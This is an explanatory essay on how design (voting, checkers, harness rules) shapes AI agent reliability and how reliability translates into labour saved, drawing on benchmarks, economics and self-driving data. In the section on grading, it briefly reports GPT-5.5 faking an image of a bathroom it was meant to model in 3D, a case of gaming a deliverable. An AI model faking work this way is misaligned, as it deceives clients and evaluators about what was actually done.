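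Reliability also depends on how votes are combined. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine workers who report to one supervisor with nine who report to three team leads. If each lead passes on only the majority decision of three workers, the vote counts are lost. When the workers are independent and each is correct 90% of the time, this two-stage vote fails about 2.6 times as often as a direct vote of all nine. If the leads pass on the vote counts as well, the result is the same as in the direct vote.

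### Evidence that failures coincide

In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. The case for it rested on the belief that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that belief in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

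Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

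In their counts, an average version failed on about 700 cases per million. Across all possible groups of three versions, at least two failed on an average of about 37 cases per million, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting therefore reduced failures about 19-fold, whereas independent failures would have allowed a reduction of more than 600-fold.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson attribute the examples they describe to misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer keeps few digits. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so separating the teams didn't prevent them.

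Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, but supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what the experiment had done. Butler and Finelli later argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability levels that aircraft need. Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes about as many trials as testing the pair as a single system.

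The high cost of writing a program several times kept the method rare outside safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models write programs cheaply.

Different language models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, the rate was 97% for two related Llama models. It was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection and gave the same wrong answer on about 22% of all questions. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, so a firm that chooses the best models for a vote may also be choosing the ones whose errors are most alike.

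*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models gave wrong answers to the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro test. If each model had even a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the other models, we would expect about 0.02 such questions. Some of the 160 may have wrong answer keys, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

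Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models' legal knowledge and found that their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models each scored only 75% but made errors independently, their majority would be correct about 98% of the time. In the test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote gained little from wrong answers being split among several options.

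### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work very well when errors don't coincide. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the goal was to make every one correctly.

MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. The call receives the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. Because no call sees the rest of the history, earlier text can't confuse it. The system repeats each call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

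$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Suppose a call is wrong once in 1,000 times, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues observed for short responses. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Requiring a two-vote lead before accepting each move lowers the chance of at least one wrong move to about 65%, and requiring a three-vote lead lowers it to about 0.1%.

With a lead of three, the solution took more than three million calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. By the same formula, a billion moves would need a lead of four for a 90% chance of success. But if each call had to produce 10,000 moves instead of one, the cost would be thousands of times higher, because two calls would rarely agree on such a long answer.

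MAKER also throws away any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around a tenth of the time. When the team repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than if their errors had been independent. Even with these rules, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

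The system made no errors in its full run, which supports a failure rate of at most about three per million moves under the earlier rule for tests without a failure. If the rate were that high, a second run would have only about a 5% chance of being perfect. The claim that MAKER can complete the task reliably therefore rests mostly on the formula and on the measured error rate of single calls.

The puzzle has several properties that most work lacks. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model did not have to plan. All the moves were of the same kind and about equally easy. A short description could capture the entire situation, and nobody changed it partway through. Most importantly, each step has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. Two good replies to an angry customer, by contrast, are rarely identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language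 model could judge which answers are equivalent, but that model's errors would then also affect the result.

*LEAD* (2026) found that a few hard steps can make step-by-step solving fail, even with voting. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, the o4-mini model was wrong on at most 8% of attempts at any step, which is consistent with MAKER's success. The paper also tested Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of counters have to change places along a row. Most steps were nearly error-free, but on a few hard ones both o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time in the larger versions of the puzzle. A single such step stops the whole solution, and voting makes an error on it more likely. If a model gets a step right 45% of the time, the correct answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 35% of the time, and one that requires a lead of ten only 12%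 of the time.

The steps that were hard often differed between models, so mixing models might get past some of them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) argues that MAKER fits its general theory of agent networks, but calls the match structural and does not claim that the mechanism is the same.

### Checking and trying again

A *checker* is a test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a component's output. Suppose a component succeeds 90% of the time, and its checker catches 95% of errors and never rejects good work. In 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 900 correct outputs and five wrong ones, so 99.4% of accepted outputs are correct. If the component tries again after every rejection, it averages 1.1 attempts per task.

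Real checkers also reject good work. Let α again be the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects, β the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and *s* the component's success rate. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is

$$\frac{s(1-\alpha)}{s(1-\alpha)+(1-s)\beta}$$

| Checker | Accepted work that is correct | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of errors, rejects no good work | 99.4% | 1.10 |
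| Catches 95% of errors, rejects 20% of good work | 99.3% | 1.38 |
| Catches 95% of errors, rejects 90% of good work | 94.7% | 10.5 |
| Catches 50% of errors, rejects no good work | 94.7% | 1.05 |

A moderate number of false rejections makes the system slower and more expensive but hardly affects the quality of the accepted work. However, an extremely strict checker can end up no better than a lax one, because it rejects so much work that the component makes many more attempts, and more errors get through.

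The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same 90% chance of success. If Agent A always gets gift card refunds wrong, the checker has a 5% chance of missing the error on each attempt. With unlimited retries it will eventually miss one, so every gift card refund ends up wrong and the system succeeds 90% of the time, the same as without a checker. If the firm allows three attempts before passing the request to a person, about 14% of gift card refunds are wrong. If it passes them on after the first rejection, only 5% are. Retries help when failures are random, but requests that Agent A consistently gets wrong need to go to a different component.

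The checker may also miss the errors that the component tends to make, especially if both are language models. Testers therefore have to measure its 95% detection rate on the component's real mistakes, not on mistakes they planted.

Retries also require that a rejected attempt does no harm. Suppose the firm handles 1,000 refunds with the first checker in the table. About six wrong payments go out if the checker examines each decision before any money moves, but about 110 go out if it examines them afterwards, because the 105 it rejects have already left the account. If the checker that rejects 20% of good work examined decisions after payment, the agent would also repeat about 250 correct payments, unless the payment program refuses to refund an order twice. An agent whose actions are irreversible should therefore prepare each action, have it checked, and only then carry it out.

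### Rules in the surrounding software

Software around a model can also prevent mistakes. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal. They gave three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol, from least to most expensive) two attempts at each of 87 tasks. Many failures came after the agent had done the difficult part. For example, an agent would write a working server, confirm that it responded, and finish, but the server would shut down when the agent's session ended.

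Agarwal and Jain wrote rules for such situations. When an agent that has started a server tries to finish, one rule requires it to restart the server separately from its session and test it again. Another blocks the agent from altering a damaged database until it has made a complete copy, because a careless repair could destroy the only evidence. The rules contain no solutions, and the model stays the same.

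| Model | Success in both attempts, without and with rules | Success in at least one attempt, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 50.6%, 54.0% | 69.0%, 72.4% |
| Terra | 55.2%, 60.9% | 73.6%, 80.5% |
| Sol | 64.4%, 73.6% | 86.2%, 87.4% |

The rules mainly helped Sol repeat its success on tasks it had already sometimes completed. With the rules, Sol succeeded twice on eight more tasks, but it succeeded at least once on only one more. Sol's rules applied to most tasks and raised its costs by 48%, while Terra's rules were narrower and raised its costs by only 1%.

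A randomised experiment tested whether the rules helped because of their content or only because they interrupted the agent. On the 14 tasks that Terra's rules covered, it succeeded in 61% of attempts with the real rules and 39% with none. When it was interrupted at the same moments with a generic request to review its work, the success rate was 36%. Telling it to verify its work on every task gave a rate of 39%, and asking it to reconsider gave 43%. General instructions to be careful were therefore less effective than rules based on what usually goes wrong.

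These gains need independent confirmation. The main comparison, between the real rules and the generic interruptions, has a 95% interval from 7 to 46 percentage points and a p-value of 0.061. Agarwal and Jain developed the rules on the same group of tasks, and they co-founded the company that makes the software. Rules also can't supply an ability the model lacks. In both attempts at one task, the agent followed the rule to compare its program's output with the original, but still failed because it couldn't write an equivalent program.

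### How the design changes the distance to the target

Suppose the whole refund system must succeed 99.9% of the time. For each design, the table shows the system's success rate with a component that succeeds 90% of the time, and the success rate the component would need to meet the target. Suppose also that failures are independent except where stated, and that the vote counter never fails.

| Design | System's success rate with a 90% component | Component success rate needed for 99.9% |
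|---|---|---|
| Ten steps in a chain, no backup | 35% | 99.99% |
| One component alone | 90% | 99.9% |
| Three copies, majority vote | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| Three copies, a fifth of failures shared | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Nine copies, majority vote | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Nine copies, a fifth of failures shared | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Checker that catches 95% of errors, with retries | 99.4% | 98.0% |

The same component is already good enough for one of these designs, but its failure rate has to fall about a thousandfold for the ten-step chain. How close a component is to full reliability therefore depends on the design around it, including how many failures the copies share. In the designs with shared failures, going from three copies to nine barely changes the success rate each component needs, so the firm would do better to spend its money finding the shared cause.

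## Turning reliability into a share of human work

To turn a success rate into a share of human work, a firm has to count the minutes that people still spend on the work, including the time they take to instruct the agent and check its output. A highly reliable agent may save little labour if instructing and checking take a long time, while one far below its reliability target may save a lot if its mistakes are quick to spot.

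### Labour saved when a person checks everything

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and a firm gives it to an agent. A person checks the result in ten minutes and does the task from scratch if it is wrong. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the person spends ten minutes on every task and another 60 on one task in ten, an average of 16 minutes per task. The firm saves 73% of the labour. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average is 36 minutes and the firm saves 40%.

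With *H* for the time a person needs to do the task, *v* for the time needed to check it and *s* for the success rate, the share of labour saved is

$$1-\frac{v+(1-s)H}{H}=s-\frac{v}{H}$$

The agent saves labour only if its success rate is higher than checking time as a share of task time. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time therefore saves labour if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task. But even a perfect agent saves only 83% of the labour if a person still spends ten minutes checking each hour-long task.

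The formula assumes that the person catches every error, and it leaves out the time needed to write instructions. Spending five minutes per task on instructions would lower each saving by another eight percentage points. An Epoch AI essay on the models of 2025 gives email as an example. Language models could write a good reply, but they lacked information about what the two correspondents had discussed in person and whether the user wanted the job he had been offered. Explaining this context can take longer than writing the email.

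### When the firm can stop checking

Skipping the checks saves ten minutes per task but lets errors through. Suppose each error then takes staff 1,000 minutes to put right, on top of the 60 minutes needed to redo the task. This is the cost of failure introduced earlier, measured in minutes.

| Success rate | Labour saved, 10-minute checks | Labour saved, 30-minute checks | Labour saved, no checks |
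|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 40% | −77% |
| 95% | 78% | 45% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% | 49% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 50% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 83% | 50% | 99.8% |

As long as the firm checks everything, raising the agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the saving in human time by less than one percentage point. But if the firm stops checking when the agent reaches 99.9%, human time per task drops from about ten minutes to about one, and the saving rises from 83% to 98% with no further improvement in the agent.

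The jump is this large because the firm kept checking past the break-even point. With ten-minute checks, checking and not checking take the same amount of human time at a 99% success rate, so a firm that stopped checking there would see no sudden change. Each further nine of reliability would then remove nine-tenths of the remaining human time. With 30-minute checks, the break-even point falls to 97%, because skipping a longer check saves more time. If an unnoticed error used up 100,000 minutes of human time, the firm should keep the ten-minute checks until the agent reached 99.99%.

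The firm also needs evidence that the agent has reached the required level. The checks can provide it, since each checked task is a trial. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability would take 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 500 hours of checking at ten minutes per trial.

### Why doubling the time horizon does not double automation

In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned against converting longer time horizons directly into more automation. An agent with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more labour to fix. Suppose the failure rate falls from 10% to 5% while the average repair time rises from 60 minutes to 120. If checking each task takes ten minutes, the person still spends an average of 16 minutes per task, so the saving stays at 73%.

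Kwa also wrote that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. Automating an hour-long task that nobody checks breaks even at 98% if each error wastes 50 hours of work. To calculate how much a given horizon speeds up research, he wants to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work themselves. Researchers could get these times from screen recordings, but not from benchmark scores.

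### O-ring theory

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure led the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* explains that output in this theory is calculated by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks, rather than adding them. A quality of 0.9 can mean that the product keeps 90% of its value, on average, after a worker has done that task.

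The gain from improving one task therefore depends on how good the others are, as in a chain of components. Raising the quality of one of ten tasks from 0.9 to 1 adds 3.9 percentage points to output if the other nine have a quality of 0.9, and 9.1 points if they have a quality of 0.99.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a worker has one day for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day he spends on it. If he spends half a day on each, output is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine does one task with a quality of 0.4, he can spend the whole day on the other, and output rises to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, even though the machine does its task worse than he did.

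The illustration shows why a firm can't decide what to automate by comparing the machine with the worker one task at a time. Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by considering the effort of handing work back and forth between people and AI. Suppose two consecutive steps each take a person 20 minutes, and checking takes 15 minutes whether the agent has done one step or both. With a 70% success rate per step, giving the agent either step alone raises the human time for that step from 20 minutes to 21. Giving it both steps, with one check at the end, cuts the total human time from 40 minutes to about 35.

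Many forecasts of job losses add up the tasks in each occupation that AI could do. According to Gans and Goldfarb, these forecasts overstate how many people AI will displace if the tasks depend on one another. Pay can even rise when AI does only some of the tasks, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. In the example of the worker with two tasks, output rises by 60% while he does only one of them.

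### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is about time, whereas O-ring theory is about quality. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a computation that can't run faster limits the speed of the whole. If a firm makes a share *f* of a process *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

If the firm automates 90% of the process and that part then takes no time, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the whole process is at most ten times as fast. If the automated part is only ten times as fast, the whole process is 5.3 times as fast.

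AI often speeds up a task without speeding up the checking. If each hour-long task takes ten minutes to check, even a perfect agent can make a person at most six times as productive. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic when Claude began to produce more code. Claude's share of the code can also be larger than its share of the work. If engineers spent half their time writing code and Claude did all of that instantly, they could get at most twice as much done.

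Suppose a firm has automated 90% of a process. If people do the remaining tenth, the process can run up to ten times as fast, according to Amdahl's law. But if that tenth is essential and nobody does it, the output is zero under O-ring theory.

### Moving people to the weak tasks

One reply to both arguments is that firms can move people to the tasks that agents do badly. If ten clerks spend 90% of their time on work an agent can do, one clerk could do the remaining work of all ten. Alternatively, all ten could keep their jobs and the firm could process ten times as many refunds. Gans and Goldfarb's model supports this reply, since in the model people do a bottleneck task better when they have more time for it.

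I think the reply is right when the leftover work is easy to separate and people have the skills to do it. It is weaker when the leftover work comes in small pieces. Suppose a refund case used to take a clerk an hour and the agent now does 54 minutes of that work. If the clerk needs six minutes to read up on the case before doing the remaining six minutes of work, the speed-up is fivefold instead of tenfold. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* attributes part of such hand-off costs to tacit and social knowledge, which is hard to pass on. A firm that wants to use all ten clerks also needs ten times as many customers.

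Some evidence suggests that the amount of work grows when people use AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. That fits the reply, but clients may also be more likely to ask for AI on projects that would have been large anyway, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

### Shares of jobs and freelance projects

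Published estimates of the share of work that is automated differ in what they count and what they divide it by. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic calculates the share of each occupation that Claude can perform by weighting each task Claude covers by Claude's success rate and the task's importance in the job. If Claude always succeeded at nine of ten equally important tasks and never at the tenth, the share would be 90%, even if the job could not be done without the tenth.

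The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents no credit for partly finished projects. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

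The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores available in July 2026: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence interval, but Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, for which a 95% Wilson interval is about 12% to 21%.

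Part of the rise came from a better set-up. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project. The newer ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticised each draft. The score also depends on how many projects are counted. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5 when evaluators had scored only 218 of the projects. If the agent had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%.

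The automation rate weights all projects equally, so a $50 logo counts as much as a $10,000 design. It also covers only some remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to clients, physical labour or a long wait for results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even a high score would not imply that AI could automate whole professions, because the projects are too well defined and self-contained.

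A 15.8% automation rate doesn't mean a 15.8% labour saving either. By the formula for supervised work, a client with a median project saves labour only if checking the agent's work takes less than 1.8 hours. On the other hand, the rate doesn't count any labour saved on a failed project that a freelancer could finish quickly. In the original tests, about 36% of failed projects had incomplete deliverables.

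Mazeika and colleagues also propose *autoflation*, a measure of money saved. It is the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls when each is done by the cheapest successful method, human or AI. It ignores the cost of failed attempts. Suppose 100 projects cost $200 each from a freelancer, and an agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds on 16. Autoflation is 12%, but the client would save that much only by knowing in advance which 16 projects to give the agent. A client who tries the agent on every project pays $5,000 for the attempts and $16,800 to freelancers for the other 84, which is 9% more than the original $20,000.

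The Center for AI Safety found that success on these projects doesn't fall as they get longer, so a time horizon can't summarise the results. The agents still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some long coding projects in minutes. Time horizons also depend on the type of work. Kwa reports that METR's methods produced time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

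### Who grades the work

The index depends on human evaluators, and an AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety gave much higher scores than people did. The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier agents, which people had scored at 3.3% on average. The judge then gave 17.9% to GPT-5.5, which people scored at 6.3%, and 18.8% to Opus 4.8, which people scored at 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

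This result matters for Anthropic's *R&D Automation Index*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Its own models made the ratings, as the company pointed out. If they overrated Claude as much as the Center's judge overrated the newer agents, the true August share would be about 9% to 11%. There is no direct evidence of such an error, and the increase would still be large. But the Center's judge rated the older agents accurately and overrated the newer ones, so this kind of bias can exaggerate the increase as well as the share.

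The numerator is work that Claude leads under human supervision, which isn't the same as labour saved. If supervision took a third of the time people would have needed for the work, a share of 26% would save about 17% of the labour. Even if Claude's part took no time, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.35, assuming that the 26% refers to working time.

### The AGI score

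Some percentages describe an AI system's abilities instead of its work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, with up to ten points for each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four points for visual processing, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

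The 57% is a share of full marks on tests of human abilities, not a share of jobs or tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Adding up the points lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. He proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages,

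$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where *sᵢ* is the score on ability *i* and *n* is the number of abilities. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product, which follows the logic of O-ring theory. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak abilities even more. Fourati's preferred score is the average of *Mₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

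| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%.)

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 gets 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as the smallest detectable competence. The 16% corresponds to replacing zeros with one-millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1% would raise the geometric mean to 39%. His preferred score would be about 22% if zeros were left unchanged and 36% if they were replaced with 1%. The choice of replacement is somewhat arbitrary, because a short test can hardly distinguish an ability of 0% from one of 1%.

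The strict averages also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but that figure averages five skills, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the five would be 19%. He also argues that GPT-5 Pro's score of roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for his figure, because the two scores are percentages of different things and another benchmark could have matched a different figure.

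Fourati's measure is better at showing where an improvement would matter most. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 30%, the arithmetic mean would go up by only three points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would go from 16% to 55%.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the objection in their own paper. They write that the total "could be misleading", since a system that scored 90% with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) says that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Khoja, who co-authored the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028. At that level the choice of average matters less, because a system that loses fewer than five points in total must get more than half marks for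 every ability.

For a particular job, the ten scores are more useful than any average of them. A firm that handles refunds in writing can ignore GPT-5's score of zero for musical judgement, but not its zero for memory storage if the firm expects the agent to learn from last week's mistakes.

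## Estimating how much work remains

A refund agent that succeeds 90% of the time has one of the three nines it needs for a 99.9% target. A third of the work is done only if each nine takes the same effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, claimed this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work".

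Karpathy guessed that his team got through two or three nines in about five years, or 20 to 30 months for each. He was speaking from experience and gave no measurements, so his claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is best treated as a hypothesis. If it's right, the refund agent still needs twice as much work as it has already had, provided the firm did the work for the first nine itself. A firm that bought a language model that already settled 90% of requests doesn't yet know how much work a nine takes.

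### What reliability-growth models predict

Engineers have long measured how a product improves when a team tests it, fixes the causes of the failures and goes on testing. In 1964, J. T. Duane divided the total test time by the number of failures so far and plotted the result against test time, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell roughly on a straight line. NIST's *Duane plots*, part of a handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that many other engineers have seen the same pattern. It means that the expected number of failures by time *t* is

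$$M(t)=a\,t^{1-\beta}$$

where *a* is a constant and β, the *growth slope*, is the slope of the line. The average time between failures at that point is

$$\frac{1}{M'(t)}=\frac{t^{\beta}}{a(1-\beta)}$$

To make this ten times as long, the team must multiply its total test time by 10^(1/β). For an AI agent, the number of tasks can replace test time.

| Growth slope | Total testing for one more nine | Total failures seen by then | Total testing for two more nines |
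|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 times as much | 215 times as many | 4.6 million times as much |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.6 | 46 times | 4.6 times | 2,154 times |

According to NIST, nearly all improvement programmes have slopes between 0.3 and 0.6. A slope of 0.3 indicates a minimally effective programme, and 0.6 is close to the best that engineers achieve. In one NIST example, a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours, with a slope of 0.437 and an average of 333 hours between failures by the end. At that slope, a tenfold improvement would take a total of about 290,000 hours, or 33 years with one copy of the system.

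The *Crow-AMSAA model* is a statistical version of Duane's that treats failures as random events whose rate follows his curve. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* points out that Duane's original method can't test whether an apparent improvement is just chance. Estimates from a few failures are still rough with the statistical version. For a system with ten failures in 1,500 hours, NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 310 hours between failures, with an 80% interval from 158 to 549 hours.

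If work means testing, or fixing failures one by one, these models contradict Karpathy's claim. With a slope of 0.4, the refund agent has a third of its nines but has had only one hundred-thousandth of the testing it needs. The claim can still hold for calendar time if the amount of testing grows exponentially. If total testing doubles every *D* months, the time per nine is constant:

$$\text{months per nine}=\frac{D\log_2 10}{\beta}\approx\frac{3.3\,D}{\beta}$$

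With a slope of 0.4 and a doubling every six months, each nine takes about four years.

The number of repairs per nine can stay constant too. In the experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, each nine took about two repairs, but the remaining bugs took longer and longer to show up. A fault that spoils one request in 10,000 takes 10,000 requests to appear, on average. Unless testers can create the rare situations that trigger such faults, they need at least ten times as much testing for each additional nine.

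### What self-driving cars show

Karpathy based his claim on self-driving cars, which have a long public record. He cited a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986 and a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020. One perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that needs intervention once every 100 miles has a 90% chance of completing ten miles without help.

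From 2014, California required companies to report *disengagements*, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode because of a technical failure or a safety concern. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimated how disengagements per mile changed at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The last column of the table below converts their monthly trends into months per nine, with approximate 95% ranges.

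| Company | Miles per disengagement | Monthly change in disengagements per mile | Months per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12,000 | −2.1% | 110 (44 to no improvement) |
| Cruise | 8,300 | −7.0% | 32 (24 to 47) |
| Pony AI | 4,400 | −13.6% | 16 (10 to 36) |
| Zoox | 1,700 | +0.8% | no improvement (62 at best) |

Cruise's rate of improvement is close to Karpathy's estimate for Tesla. Waymo, which had the best record, shows no clear trend. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) notes that Waymo had just gone from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in a year, so its improvement seems to have slowed afterwards. Miles per disengagement can also fall, as Nuro's did from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group.

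These numbers are a poor measure of reliability, though. Robohub notes that different teams report different things. Some disengagements come from the car and others from the safety driver, who may take over unnecessarily or fail to notice a danger. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the rate depends on the drivers' skill as well as the software. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the reports leave out simulations, tests in other states and trips under commercial permits, and that the department didn't design them for comparing companies. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's technology chief, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use (Claims Journal, 2020). In April 2026, California stopped requiring companies to report disengagements.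 Companies now report other data, including total miles, system failures and cars stranded in traffic.

### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are a better measure because a safe car is supposed to avoid them. Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes.

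| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Lead in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 0.8 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 1.2 |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82% and 99%. The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the table doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

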